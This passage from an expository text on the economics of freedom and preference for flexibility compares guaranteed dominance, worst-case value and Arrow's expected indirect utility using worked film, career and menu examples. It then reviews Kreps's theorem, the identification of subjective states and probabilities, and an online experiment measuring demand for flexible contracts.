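Sen's test does not reflect the value of y here, though it does not give a wrong answer. No single film in {w, y, z} is at least as good as both w and z in both moods, so the test leaves {w, y, z} and {w, z} unranked. For a related reason, Foster finds the case for Sen's test somewhat weaker than the case for guaranteed dominance. The test does not specify how the person chooses when she doesn't yet know her mood. If she finds the two moods equally likely and goes by the average, then w, y and z are all worth 0 to her, and y is no more useful than before.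 The value of y as a safe option therefore depends on how cautious she is as well as on when she chooses.

### Dominance and the worst case

Kamala's cautious rule is similar to the worst-case value of a set, but the two assume different sequences of events. The worst-case value assumes that she chooses a film after learning her mood. Under the cautious rule she has to choose in advance, so she finds the value of each film in the worst mood for it and picks the film for which this value is highest.

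| Set | Worst-case value, choosing after she learns her mood | Best worst outcome, choosing before she learns it |
|---|---|---|
| {w} | −5 | −5 |
| {y} | 0 | 0 |
| {z} | −3 | −3 |
| {w, y} | 0 | 0 |
| {w, z} | 3 | −3 |
| {w, y, z} | 3 | 0 |

For {w, z}, the two columns differ by 6, which is how much the guarantee improves if she can learn her mood before choosing. The columns are the same for a single film, since she has nothing to decide.

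If A dominates B, A's worst-case value is at least as high as B's, but it may not be higher even if A strictly dominates B. Adding w to {y} raises the set's value to Kamala from 0 to 5 in a dance mood and does not lower it in a fight mood, so {w, y} strictly dominates {y}, but both sets have a worst-case value of 0.

Ranking by worst-case value violates Kreps's condition on added options too. Suppose a diner may want steak, chicken or fish, and values the dish she wants at 1 and the others at 0. Adding fish to {steak} leaves the worst-case value at 0, because she might still want chicken. Adding fish to {steak, chicken} raises it from 0 to 1. By this ranking, fish improves only the larger menu, although a diner who wants fish is better off in both cases.

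Guaranteed dominance also requires less information than the worst-case value. It uses only the order of the options within each state, while the worst-case value also requires us to compare a dance film in a dance mood with a fight film in a fight mood. Suppose Kamala decides that every film gives her 10 more in a dance mood than she had thought. This doesn't affect any comparison by guaranteed dominance, but the worst-case value of {z} rises from −3 to 3 while that of {y} stays at 0, so their order reverses.

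Adding a rule of caution to guaranteed dominance gives the worst-case ranking. Suppose that Kamala follows guaranteed dominance wherever it applies, and that when a set fails to dominate a sure amount, she prefers the sure amount. The set {w, y} is worth 5 or 0. It dominates a sure 0, so she ranks it at least that high. It does not dominate any sure amount above 0, so she prefers any such amount to the set. She therefore treats {w, y} as worth exactly 0, its worst-case value.

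*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) discusses a similar pair of rules for social decisions in which experts disagree about probabilities. A unanimity rule ranks one policy above another only if every expert's probabilities support it, so it generally leaves some policies unranked. A precautionary rule ranks all policies by their lowest expected utility under any expert's probabilities. It settles the comparisons that unanimity leaves open by assuming that the most pessimistic expert is right about each policy, not by finding further agreement among the experts. If the experts collectively held every possible view, the two rules would become guaranteed dominance and the worst-case ranking.

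### Is it a defect to leave sets unranked?

Arrow thought that a concept of freedom needed a complete ordering to have "any operational meaning", a phrase Foster quotes from a 1995 essay in which Arrow proposed to understand freedom as flexibility in the face of several possible preferences. In *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006), Arrow described difficulties in the existing analyses and gave his own interpretation mild support.

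Guaranteed dominance falls short of Arrow's standard, though perhaps by less than one would expect. Kamala's four films form 15 possible sets, which make 105 pairs. Guaranteed dominance ranks 78 of these pairs, even though her two moods are exact opposites. Set inclusion ranks 50, and Sen's test ranks 28.

In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen defended incomplete rankings for two reasons. Ideas such as well-being and inequality may be too ambiguous for any complete ranking to represent them accurately, and we can act on the comparisons we have settled without waiting to settle the rest. Both reasons apply to opportunity sets. Whether {w} is better than {z} depends on how likely each mood is and how much Kamala enjoys a good film in each. If she knows neither, it seems right to leave the two sets unranked. A city choosing between cinemas can still rule out any that another dominates, and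 then choose among the rest on grounds such as cost.

Complete rankings that extend guaranteed dominance often disagree about the pairs it does not rank. Foster proposes one that counts the options in each effective set. It gives the same ranking as indirect utility when only one preference is possible, and the same ranking as counting all the options in each set when every preference is possible. By this measure {w, x} scores 2 and {y} scores 1, but {y} has the higher worst-case value, 0 compared with −2 for {w, x}.

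Another drawback of counting effective options is that the ranking of two sets can change when neither set does. {w, x} and {y, z} both score 2. If a studio releases a new film that lies between w and x, {w, x} effectively contains it and scores 3, so it ranks above {y, z}, although Kamala would never choose the new film over both w and x.

When every preference is possible, guaranteed dominance is set inclusion. Nishimura and Ok proved that the complete ranking closest to set inclusion is counting, which ranks sets by their number of options. Someone who insists on a complete ranking and considers only flexibility will therefore end up with counting, and with its problem of treating a red car and a blue car as two options even though they barely differ.

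But incompleteness also has a drawback when a person makes several choices in a row. Suppose Kamala holds a ticket that lets her choose between w and x, and someone offers to swap it for a ticket to z. Guaranteed dominance does not rank {w, x} against {z}, so she may accept. If she is then offered w in exchange for z, she may accept again, because these are also unranked. She would then hold {w}, which is strictly worse than {w, x}, although guaranteed dominance ruled out neither swap.

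Kamala can avoid this by remembering which sets she has given up and refusing any set that one of them dominates. This is easy enough for one filmgoer with two offers, harder for a government whose ministers and budgets change, and impossible for a statistical office that has to publish a single figure for each district. Arrow's demand has more force for governments and statistical offices, and he met it by assigning a probability to each possible preference.

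## Expected indirect utility: averaging over states

Arrow gave each possible preference a probability and a utility function, and measured a set by its expected indirect utility. For a set A, this is

E(A) = Σ p_s × V_s(A), summed over all states s,

where, as in the restaurant example, p_s is the probability of state s and V_s(A) is the value of A in that state. Suppose Jill thinks she will prefer engineering with probability 0.7 and teaching with probability 0.3, and she values whichever career she prefers at 10 and the other at 4. Engineering alone is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, teaching alone is worth 5.8, and a choice between them is worth 10. Every set gets a number, so no two sets remain unranked.

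Economists had worked on the idea long before Arrow used it to measure freedom. Koopmans (1962) tried to state it formally in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, and published the work in 1964. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* describes his subject as "a present preference for flexibility in future preferences". A person might want to keep open the choice between different goods on the same date, or between the same goods spread differently over time. For instance, a planner who does not know what people will want in ten years may buy machinery that can make many products, even though specialised machinery would be cheaper for any one of them.

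In 1979 Kreps proved that anyone whose ranking of menus meets his two conditions chooses as if she added up the utility of a menu's best option in each of several states. His sum does not separate a state's probability from the size of its utilities. *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* later derived expected indirect utility from conditions on how people rank plans that lead to different sets in different states. Arrow's contribution, in "A Note on Freedom and Flexibility" (1995), was to propose expected indirect utility as a measure of freedom.

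The formula finds the best option in each state and then averages over the states. In *Maximizing Freedom of Decision*, Suppes considers the reverse order, which averages each option over the states and then takes the best average. He objects that anyone who values sets this way is "eliminating the concept of freedom". His objection to the reverse order is fair, because no set is then worth more than its best single option, as with the diner who had to order a week ahead.

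### What one more option adds

Suppose we add an option x to a set A. In each state, the best option in the larger set is either x or whatever was best before. The value of the set therefore rises by u_s(x) − V_s(A) if x is better, and otherwise stays the same. Weighting these gains by the probabilities of the states gives

E(A ∪ {x}) − E(A) = Σ p_s × max(0, u_s(x) − V_s(A)).

Adding teaching to engineering improves Jill's set only in the state where she prefers teaching, so the expected gain is 0.3 × (10 − 4) = 1.8.

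An option adds nothing if, in every possible state, some other option in the set is at least as good. The rotten apple adds nothing to the good one, and the 20/30 hospital adds nothing to the insurance plan. As with guaranteed dominance, an option's contribution depends on the rest of the set. If the states are equally likely, Kamala's film y adds 2.5 to {w} and nothing to {w, z}.

An option's contribution can only shrink as the set grows, since V_s(A) never falls when we add options to A. Sher (2015) notes in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom* that one more film is likely to add less to a long list than to an empty one. Two options together therefore never add more than the sum of what each would add alone.

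The gain is also proportional to the probability of the states in which the person wants the option. Suppose Ann would want to criticise her government with probability 0.001, and being able to do so would then be worth 10 to her. This freedom adds 0.01 to the value of her set. A second brand of tea that she would enjoy more, by 0.1, on one day in five adds 0.02. The freedom would add 1 if we valued speaking out at 1,000 instead of 10, but it would add nothing at any value if the probability were 0.

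Sher discusses a case in which everyone knows that Ann would never criticise the government, because she thinks she should be loyal to it whatever it does. The formula then implies that she loses nothing if the government forbids her to criticise it. It also implies that a law banning criticism only by loyal citizens would take nothing from anyone, but most of us would call such a law a serious violation of freedom.

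One reply is that Ann's right benefits other people, because a society is safer when everyone can speak out. Sher accepts that this explains a good deal, but doubts that our objection to the law depends on it. If an unpopular government passed the law just before losing power, and the backlash made similar laws less likely in future, the law would still seem wrong.

Sher solves this by adding a separate term for the intrinsic value of having access to certain options. Overall value is then α × E(A) + (1 − α) × I(A), where I(A) is the intrinsic value of the set and α lies between 0 and 1. This formula is the only one possible under fairly mild conditions. Overall value has to rise with each of the two values and depend on nothing else, and a lottery between two sets has to be worth the average of what they are worth. Using the formula amounts to evaluating Ann's set as if there were some chance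 that she would want to protest. Someone has to set that chance on moral grounds, because it is no longer a forecast of what Ann will do.

### Agreement with guaranteed dominance

If A dominates B, then V_s(A) ≥ V_s(B) in every state. Multiplying each inequality by p_s and adding them up gives E(A) ≥ E(B). If A is also strictly better in some state with positive probability, then E(A) > E(B). If the two sets are equally good in every state, then E(A) = E(B). So when every state has a positive probability, expected indirect utility ranks two sets the same way as guaranteed dominance whenever dominance ranks them.

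The probabilities must be positive. If Kamala were certain she would be in a mood to dance, {w} and {w, z} would both be worth 5, although {w, z} strictly dominates {w}.

The average can also be used to compare sets that dominance does not rank. With equal probabilities, one set has a higher average than the other in 16 of Kamala's 27 unranked pairs, and the two sets tie in the other 11.

Many of these rankings depend on the probabilities. The set {w, y} is worth 5 in a dance mood and 0 in a fight mood, while {y, z} is worth 0 in a dance mood and 3 in a fight mood. If q is the probability of a dance mood, their averages are 5q and 3(1 − q), so {w, y} is better whenever q is greater than 3/8.

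Foster suggests checking whether a ranking holds across a range of probabilities. If Kamala is sure only that q lies between 0.4 and 0.7, {w, y} is better throughout the range. If she can say only that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the two sets stay unranked. If the range covers every possible probability, the test becomes guaranteed dominance, because the range then includes certainty of each mood, and A must be at least as good as B in each. Arrow's ranking and guaranteed dominance are therefore the two extremes, and a person can choose how wide a range to use according to how much she trusts her probabilities.

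### Three films that are worth nothing alone

The table shows the value of several of Kamala's sets with equal probabilities and with a dance mood less likely.

| Set | Dance mood | Fight mood | Average, moods equally likely | Average, dance mood has probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {w} | 5 | −5 | 0 | −3 |
| {y} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {z} | −3 | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| {w, y} | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| {y, z} | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
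| {w, z} | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.4 |
| {w, y, z} | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.4 |

With equal probabilities, each film is worth 0 on its own, but the pairs are worth 4, 2.5 and 1.5. The reason is that the larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. For any two options a and b, therefore,

E({a, b}) = ½ [E({a}) + E({b})] + ½ Σ p_s × |u_s(a) − u_s(b)|.

Each of the four films averages 0 on its own, so a pair is worth half the average gap between its two films. Films w and z differ by 8 in each mood, w and y by 5, and y and z by 3. Film x, which is worth 2 and −2, differs from w by only 3, so {w, x} is worth 1.5. Films w and x are both dance films, so having the pair helps little on a fight night.

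Foster points out two oddities in how the average treats combinations. First, {w} and {z} tie, but adding y to both makes the set with w better, at 2.5 against 1.5. Second, {y} is at least as good as either {w} or {z}, yet {w, z} is much better than {y}. Under guaranteed dominance, a set that is at least as good as each of two others is at least as good as the two combined, because in every state its best option is at least as good as any option in either.

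These oddities can cause mistakes when someone values the options one at a time, but not when she calculates the value of each whole set before choosing. A cinema manager who scored the four films separately would find them all equal, and might book w and x for Kamala when w and z would be worth more than twice as much. A government can make the same mistake if it scores training schemes or bus routes one by one and funds those with the highest scores, when people's needs differ from state to state.

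### When the average becomes a count

Foster shows that expected indirect utility can rank opportunity sets by the number of options they contain. This happens if every ranking of the options is equally likely and an option's utility is the number of options it beats or equals, including itself.

With three jobs, the best job then has a utility of 3, the next 2 and the last 1. A set with one job is worth 2 on average. A set with two jobs includes the favourite with probability 2/3 and otherwise the second choice, so it is worth 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2 ≈ 2.67. The full set is worth 3. In general, a set of k options out of n is worth k(n + 1)/(k + 1), which depends only on k and rises with it, though each further option adds less than the one before. This gives the same ranking that Pattanaik and Xu derived from their axioms.

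The exact utilities do not matter, provided that each place in the ranking is worth the same whichever option takes it. The count comes from the equal probabilities, which Foster regards as unrealistic. They imply that a traveller is equally likely to rank a train above both a red car and a blue car, between them, or below both. If instead she is equally likely to want a car or a train, never cares about colour, and gets utility 1 from the vehicle she wants, then two cars are worth 0.5 and a car and a train are worth 1. So anyone who defends counting as a kind of flexibility has to believe that knowing one thing about a person's tastes never helps to predict another.

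### Arrow's argument for the average

Arrow starts from the premise that "the notion of freedom must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences". If a person could have only one preference, she would only ever choose one option, and economists would have no reason to value the rest.

Sen's counterexample is a person who fasts. Her preference is fixed, but she still loses something when her food disappears. Sher adds that we would not be indifferent between choosing for ourselves and having a benevolent planner make the same choices for us, even if the planner knew our preferences as well as we do. These cases persuade me that the premise is false as a claim about freedom in general.

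It is more plausible as a claim about flexibility, which Arrow's formula measures. Arrow was more reserved than Sen about the value of freedom itself, and his 2006 comments on Sen's work end with observations from history and literature that complicate it.

Arrow's next premise is that a usable concept of freedom must rank every pair of sets. Sen replies that an ambiguous idea may not support a complete ranking, and the three films strengthen his reply. Film w is worth 5 or −5 depending on Kamala's mood, and y is worth 0 in both moods, so the average ranks {w} and {y} as equal. If the studio improves y slightly, so that it is worth 0.1 in both moods, the average ranks {y} above {w}. That is reasonable if Kamala had judged the two films equally good. But perhaps she could not decide between them, in which case an extra 0.1 need not settle the matter for her. A complete ranking allows ties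 but cannot leave two sets unranked.

A theory of flexibility does not need complete preferences. Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, start from a person who can only partly rank her future decisions but wants her present and later choices to be consistent. They show that this consistency forces her to value flexibility. A statistical office may still need a single figure for each district, but that need comes from the office's task, not from the nature of freedom.

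Finally, Arrow uses probabilities to complete the ranking. Foster points out that this requires people to agree on both the probabilities and the utilities, which can be a drawback in practice. The source of the preference also matters. In Foster's model, nature, the person's mother, or the person herself could select it. A probability describes a mood that comes over Kamala more naturally than a decision that Jill has yet to make. If Jill thinks she is unlikely to decide to teach, the formula gives teaching little weight, although the decision is entirely hers.

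One can keep Arrow's formula without his probabilities. Sher describes a measure that assigns a value to each attribute an option might have. The value of a set is the sum of the values of the attributes that at least one of its options has. Suppose that for a traveller, speed is worth 3, comfort 1 and a low price 2. A fast and comfortable train is worth 4, a cheap coach is worth 2, and a set containing both is worth 6. Adding a taxi that is also fast and comfortable leaves the value at 6.

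Sher proves that the two approaches generate essentially the same measures. In this example, a value of 3 for speed could mean that the traveller will be in a hurry with probability 0.3, in which case a fast journey would be worth 10. It could also mean that being able to travel fast is worth 3, however rarely she hurries. We need evidence about the traveller to support the first reading, and a judgement about which abilities matter to support the second. Under the second, the formula can give Ann's right to criticise the government as much weight as we think it deserves, but Arrow's justification, that she might need the right, no longer applies.

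### Comparing a person's possible selves

The average adds utilities from different states, so they must be measured in a common unit. In a dance mood, Kamala can say that the step from y to w is two and a half times as large as the step from y to x. But she cannot infer from her choices in that mood whether a step of 1 there matters as much as a step of 1 in a fight mood.

If we double all her utilities in the fight mood, she still ranks the films in the same order in each mood, and the relative sizes of the utility differences within each mood do not change. But the value of {y, z} rises from 1.5 to 3 and overtakes that of {w, y}, which stays at 2.5. Making a fight mood twice as likely as a dance mood would also reverse the ranking of the two sets. Only the product of probability and utility enters the sum, so a mistake about how much a state matters has the same effect as a mistake about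 how likely it is.

Adding a constant to every film's utility in one mood can change the ranking by worst-case value, but not the ranking by average. If every film gives Kamala 10 more units of utility in a dance mood, every set's average rises by 5. The average requires her to compare utility differences across moods, but not utility levels.

The comparison is harder in some cases than in others. Kamala has been in both moods many times and can remember how much a good film meant to her in each. Jill has never been a teacher, and the Jill who would prefer teaching might differ in many other ways from the Jill who would prefer engineering. Sher notes that weighing even one person's internal states may require a value judgement.

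Suppose Jill is equally likely to have either of two sets of preferences. With the first, she would be content in almost any job, valuing teaching at 10 and engineering at 9. With the second, she would value engineering at 10 and be miserable as a teacher, at 0. Engineering alone is then worth 9.5 and teaching alone only 5, so the ranking follows the second set of preferences, where the gap between the jobs is larger. That seems right if she really would suffer more with those preferences, but less clearly right if she would merely use a wider range of numbers to describe the same feelings. Economists face this problem when they compare different people, and it remains when the different preferences are possible preferences of one person. They often use money as the common unit, but a pound may itself matter more in one state than in another.

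### Whether to be cautious

With equal probabilities, {w, y} and {x, z} both have an average value of 2.5. The first is worth 5 or 0, depending on Kamala's mood, and the second is worth 2 or 3. A cautious person would prefer {x, z}. We can represent this caution by applying a function g, which always rises but ever more slowly, to the set's value in each state before averaging. If g is the square root, {w, y} scores about 1.12 and {x, z} about 1.57. The ranking still agrees with guaranteed dominance because g always rises. The more sharply g bends, the closer the ranking comes to the ranking by worst-case value.

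As long as the options are definite things like films, the cautious average is an ordinary expected indirect utility with different numbers for the films, because the square root of the highest utility is the highest of the square roots. Whether Kamala should be cautious therefore depends on what the original numbers mean. If they already reflect her attitude to risk, so that she is indifferent between a sure 2.5 and an even chance of 5 or 0, taking square roots would count her caution twice.

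Caution matters when chance also affects which options she gets. Sher's condition on lotteries, that a chance of one set or another is worth the probability-weighted average of the two, rules out any extra caution. In his example, a group of people share a bicycle. If it is missing one time in three, and having it is worth 9 more than staying at home, the shared bicycle is worth 6, the same as a sure benefit of 6. (In Sher's story, someone else needs the bicycle at the same time only one time in six, but it is missing more often because people keep it in their rooms in case they want it. Without this hoarding it would be worth 7.5.) Someone who dislikes uncertainty might accept a sure benefit of less than 6 instead.

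However, extra caution can make a person's ranking depend on when a coin is tossed, even though the timing should not matter. Suppose one cinema is worth 4 to Kamala in a dance mood and 0 in a fight mood, another is the reverse, and a third is worth 1.5 in either mood. The moods are equally likely, and a friend offers to toss a coin to decide between the first two cinemas. Either way, Kamala's evening is equally likely to be worth 4 or 0.

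If the friend tosses the coin before Kamala knows her mood, she faces one cinema with two possible moods, and the square-root rule gives ½ × √4 + ½ × √0 = 1. If he tosses it afterwards, she can expect 2 whichever mood she is in, and the rule gives √2, or about 1.41. The rule gives the third cinema √1.5, or about 1.22, so she would choose it over the early toss but not over the late one. The plain average for the coin toss is 2 in both cases.

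## What choices between sets reveal about states and probabilities

Averaging over states requires a list of the states, a probability for each and utilities in a common unit. A careers adviser could ask Jill for all of these, but economists prefer to infer them from choices, since people may not know the answers or may misstate them. A diner who drives further to a restaurant that serves both dishes shows that she thinks she might want either. It is less clear from her choice how likely she thinks she is to want each dish, or how much she would mind missing the one she wants.

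### Kreps's theorem

Kreps considers a person who can rank every menu made from a finite list of options. His two conditions are monotonicity and the rule that an option that improves a menu also improves any smaller menu within it. He proved that her ranking meets both exactly when there is a list of states, with a utility for each option in each state, such that the person ranks menus by

K(A) = Σ V_s(A), summed over all states s,

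where V_s(A) is again the utility of the best option in A in state s. She need not think in terms of states, but she chooses as if she did.

One half of the proof is easy because both conditions hold for the value of the best option in each state, and so for the sum of these values across states.

For the other half, we have to build the states from the ranking. Suppose Jill likes a list of jobs best if it includes both engineering and teaching, next best if it includes engineering but not teaching, then teaching but not engineering, and least if it offers only clerical work. Adding a clerical job never improves a list that already includes engineering or teaching.

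This ranking determines the effective opportunity sets, because D(A) contains exactly the options that bring no gain when added to A. Jill has four: {clerical}, {teaching, clerical}, {engineering, clerical} and all three jobs. For each of them except the last, one can create a state in which every job outside the set is worth the same positive amount and every job inside it is worth nothing. In that state, a list of jobs is worth the positive amount if it includes a job outside the set, and nothing otherwise. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique call the closure operator for such a two-valued preference a binary classifier.

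A has guaranteed dominance over B exactly when A does at least as well as B in every one of these states. In the state built from D(A), A's payoff is zero. If A does at least as well as B in every state, B's payoff there must also be zero, so B lies inside D(A). Conversely, if B lies inside D(A), every effective set that contains A also contains B, so A receives a state's payoff whenever B does.

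The last step is to choose the amounts so that the totals follow Jill's ranking. A list misses the amount in every state whose set contains the list, so lists further down the ranking have to miss more. One can assign the amounts from the top of the ranking down. Jill strictly prefers a larger effective set to a smaller one inside it, so when one reaches a set, the sets that contain it already have their amounts. One can then make the new amount as large as the ranking requires.

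For Jill, {engineering, clerical} can have an amount of 1 and {teaching, clerical} an amount of 2. Clerical work is in both sets, so it already misses 3, and the amount for {clerical} can be any positive number, such as 1. The last column shows Jill's expected indirect utility using the earlier figures, which gave her a 0.7 chance of preferring engineering and set the value of clerical work at 0.

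| List | State from {engineering, clerical} | State from {teaching, clerical} | State from {clerical} | Total | Expected indirect utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {engineering, teaching} | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| {engineering} | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8.2 |
| {teaching} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.8 |
| {clerical} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns of totals put the lists in the same order, although one is calculated from two states and the other from three. In one of the three states, Jill doesn't care which career she has as long as it isn't clerical work. Both accounts of her fit her ranking of the lists, so the ranking is no reason to prefer either one.

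### Why the sum has no probabilities

Kreps leaves probabilities out because they enter the sum only multiplied by utilities, so we cannot infer either one separately from choices between menus. He called the representation basically ordinal, since only the order of the menus matters and many formulas produce the same order.

The same ranking of menus may be represented either by adding utilities across states or by combining them in another way. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, construct a ranking by multiplying the utilities of two states and adding that of a third. They then find different utilities whose sum ranks all the menus in the same way.

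The diner who prefers {steak, chicken} to {steak}, and {steak} to {chicken}, reveals only that the steak state carries more weight than the chicken state. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 fit her choices, but so do 0.6 and 0.4. Her choices between lotteries over menus can narrow down the weights. Suppose going hungry is worth 0 to her in both states, and she is indifferent between a guaranteed table at the steakhouse and a lottery with a 90% chance of a table at the restaurant serving both dishes and a 10% chance of no dinner. Then {steak} is worth 0.9 times as much to her as {steak, chicken}, and the weights must be 0.9 and 0.1.

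But the lottery still does not divide each weight into a probability and a gain, where the gain is the benefit to the diner of having the dish she wants instead of the other one. The table shows three diners who would make the same choices.

| Diner | Steak state: probability, gain | Chicken state: probability, gain | Value of {steak} | Value of {chicken} | Value of both | Worst-case value of both |
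|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually wants steak | 0.9, 1 | 0.1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wants each equally often | 0.5, 1.8 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Usually wants chicken | 0.1, 9 | 0.9, 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 |

The diner in the last row will order chicken nine nights out of ten but hardly minds missing it, and on the tenth night she cares a great deal about having steak. We cannot tell her apart from someone who nearly always wants steak by observing choices between menus, or between lotteries over menus. The worst-case value of the longer menu also differs between the three diners, so we cannot infer it from these choices either.

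### Finding the states with lotteries

Menus of lotteries do more to identify the states. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with a person who prefers longer menus, as the counting rule does. If the options are steak, chicken and fish, two quite different accounts of her states and utilities fit her preferences. Each cell gives a dish's utilities in three states.

| Dish | Account with ties | Account without ties |
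|---|---|---|
| Steak | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Chicken | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Fish | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

In the account with ties, she always has one favourite and is indifferent between the other two dishes. The account without ties shares none of these preferences, but in both accounts every menu of two dishes totals 5, the menu of three totals 6, and the single dishes all tie at a lower total.

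Suppose a menu offers steak or a coin toss between chicken and fish, and the restaurant adds a coin toss between steak and chicken. In the account with ties, the total stays at 5, because the new option is never better than the best one already on the menu. In the account without ties, the new option is her best choice in the second state, where it is worth 1.5 instead of 1, and the total rises from 4.5 to 5. If she would pay to have the extra coin toss added to the menu, the account with ties is wrong.

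Dekel and colleagues prove that choices between menus identify the states whenever there are finitely many and the person ranks lotteries by expected utility in each one. We can test whether a given preference is among her states with two menus whose values differ only for someone who has that preference. The smaller menu contains only the lotteries that stay under a utility ceiling for each candidate preference. The larger menu drops the ceiling for the preference being tested. With well-chosen ceilings, the added lotteries raise the best attainable utility under that preference and no other. If she is indifferent between the menus in every such pair, that preference is not among her states.

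One can therefore compare how uncertain two people are about their tastes. If Ann cares about every addition to a menu that Jill cares about, Ann's states include all of Jill's. If, in addition, mixing two menus with the same third menu never changes how a person ranks them, the average across states is a weighted sum. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) published a correction under the same title, with examples showing that this result needs a stronger continuity condition than they first gave.

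Choices between sets still do not reveal the probabilities of the states. When people bet on a horse race, economists infer their probabilities by assuming that a prize is worth the same whichever horse wins. The diner's states differ in what the dishes are worth to her, so that assumption would remove the differences the model describes.

### Separating probability from utility

Dekel and colleagues suggested including something that has the same value in every state, such as money. Schenone (2016), in *Identifying subjective beliefs in subjective state space models*, proved their conjecture that this identifies the probabilities of the states if total utility is the sum of the utility of the money and the utility of the food.

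A diner's preferences over small discounts can reveal how likely she thinks each state is, because a penny off a dish helps her only on nights when she orders it. If she values a penny off the steak as much as nine pence off the chicken, she thinks she is nine times as likely to want steak as chicken. This assumes that a penny matters as much to her on steak nights as on chicken nights, which might not be true if she craves steak when she is broke.

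Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, uses public information instead. In his example, a retailer signs a contract today that lets her choose tomorrow how much stock to order. Demand will be high or low, and only she will know which. The contract cannot mention demand, but it can offer her different choices depending on a public index of consumer confidence.

Suppose high and low confidence are equally likely. Under the contract, the retailer can choose a lottery that probably brings a large delivery, which suits her when demand is high, or one that probably brings a small delivery, which suits her when demand is low. Suppose raising the chance of a large delivery in the first lottery by 0.1 when confidence is high is worth as much to her as raising it by 0.3 when confidence is low. She benefits from either change only if demand is high, and each unit of probability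 then adds the same profit. She must therefore think high demand is three times as likely when confidence is high as when it is low.

Suppose a similar comparison shows that she thinks low demand is half as likely when confidence is high as when it is low. The only probabilities of high demand that meet both requirements are 0.6 when confidence is high and 0.2 when it is low.

The method fails if confidence is unrelated to demand, because the ratios are then all 1. With more than two levels of demand, it needs at least as many levels of confidence, each giving the retailer sufficiently different beliefs. It also assumes that confidence affects how likely each level of demand is, but not how much profit an order brings at that level. Sadowski proves that this assumption places no restriction on choices between contracts, so those choices could never disprove it.

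Lu and Rommeswinkel (2022), in *Preference for Flexibility from Incomplete Resolution of Uncertainty*, describe the person's states as things she expects to learn about the outside world before she chooses. Similarly, they find that her choices between sets reveal what she expects to learn, but determine her probabilities uniquely only if outcomes have the same value in every state.

People's later choices from the menus are another source of evidence. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, use both a person's ranking of menus and how often she picks each option from them. They require that she sometimes pick an option if adding it improves the menu. They also require that adding an option improve the menu if she sometimes picks it other than to break a tie. When both conditions hold, a single set of states, probabilities and utilities explains her ranking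 and her later choices, and it is unique apart from the scale and zero points of the utilities.

The frequencies give the probabilities, and the menu choices then give the gains. If the diner orders steak on 90 nights out of 100, the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 imply that her gains are equal. If she orders it on 50 nights, her gain from steak must be nine times her gain from chicken. Frequencies alone do not show how much she cares on each kind of night. In *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), combining the two kinds of data also sharpens identification for people who sometimes prefer smaller menus.

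Ahn and Sarver's method assumes that the diner's expectations match her later behaviour. If she sometimes picks a dish that she would not have paid to add, she may have overlooked a state. The frequencies still show how often that state occurs, but nothing shows how much the dish is worth to her in that state. Ahn and Sarver suggest that a diner who pays for dishes she never orders may value freedom of choice for its own sake, as some respondents who compared hospital plans seemed to.

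### Paying for flexibility in an experiment

Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, tested these ideas with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers added pairs of three-digit numbers under three contracts. The low contract paid $0.20 for 20 correct sums, the high contract paid $0.40 for 50, and the flexible contract offered both targets. Each worker tried all three, chose between contracts two at a time with small side payments attached, and then worked once more under one of her choices.

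Of 239 participants, Dean and McNeill kept the 124 who answered the payment questions sensibly. Among these, 35% would give up at least a cent to have the flexible contract instead of the low one, and also instead of the high one. Random answers would have produced this pattern in 17% of cases at most. Another 32% behaved as if they knew which target they wanted, 19% were indifferent between all the contracts, 6% preferred a contract with fewer targets and 9% were inconsistent. When Dean and McNeill also varied the low target between 5 and 20 sums, 48% preferred flexibility at some level. (The 115 excluded participants do not explain the result, since the main figure for the whole sample is higher, at 43%.)

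They then compared these choices with what the same people had done when they worked under the flexible contract.

| Participants | Number | Share who chose that target under the flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to add the 20-sum target | 67 | 37% |
| Would not pay to add it | 57 | 9% |
| Would pay to add the 50-sum target | 71 | 77% |
| Would not pay to add it | 53 | 42% |

Conversely, 83% of those who had stopped at 20 sums would pay to have that target added to the high contract, or 96% excluding people who were indifferent throughout.

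This supports Ahn and Sarver's conditions only loosely. Dean and McNeill saw each person work under the flexible contract only once, before she chose between contracts, so they had to pool people with similar preferences to estimate frequencies. In the pooled data, a group in which 37% of people always stop at 20 sums looks the same as one in which everyone stops there 37% of the time. The frequencies would measure each person's uncertainty only in the second group.

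A second experiment gives better evidence that uncertainty causes the demand for flexibility. The higher target was 30 sums, 70 sums, or either one with equal probability, in which case workers learned which only after choosing a contract. Among the 61 participants with usable answers, 23% preferred flexibility when the target was 30, 16% when it was 70, and 41% when it was random.

### What a planner can learn

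A planner who wants to respect people's preferences can infer guaranteed dominance from their choices by checking whether a person gains anything when menu B is added to menu A. The answer is the same for every list of states that fits her ranking of menus, however one divides the weights into probabilities and gains.

However, it is hard to observe that an added option has no value. Dean and McNeill could not detect preferences worth less than a cent, and a diner with a one-in-a-million chance of wanting chicken would pay far less than that for the option. She would look indifferent, and the planner would wrongly conclude that {steak} dominates {steak, chicken}. Choices are therefore more reliable evidence that one menu does not dominate another than that it does. They also reflect only the states that the person foresees. Finally, ten options form 1,023 possible menus, too many for any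 planner to ask her about.

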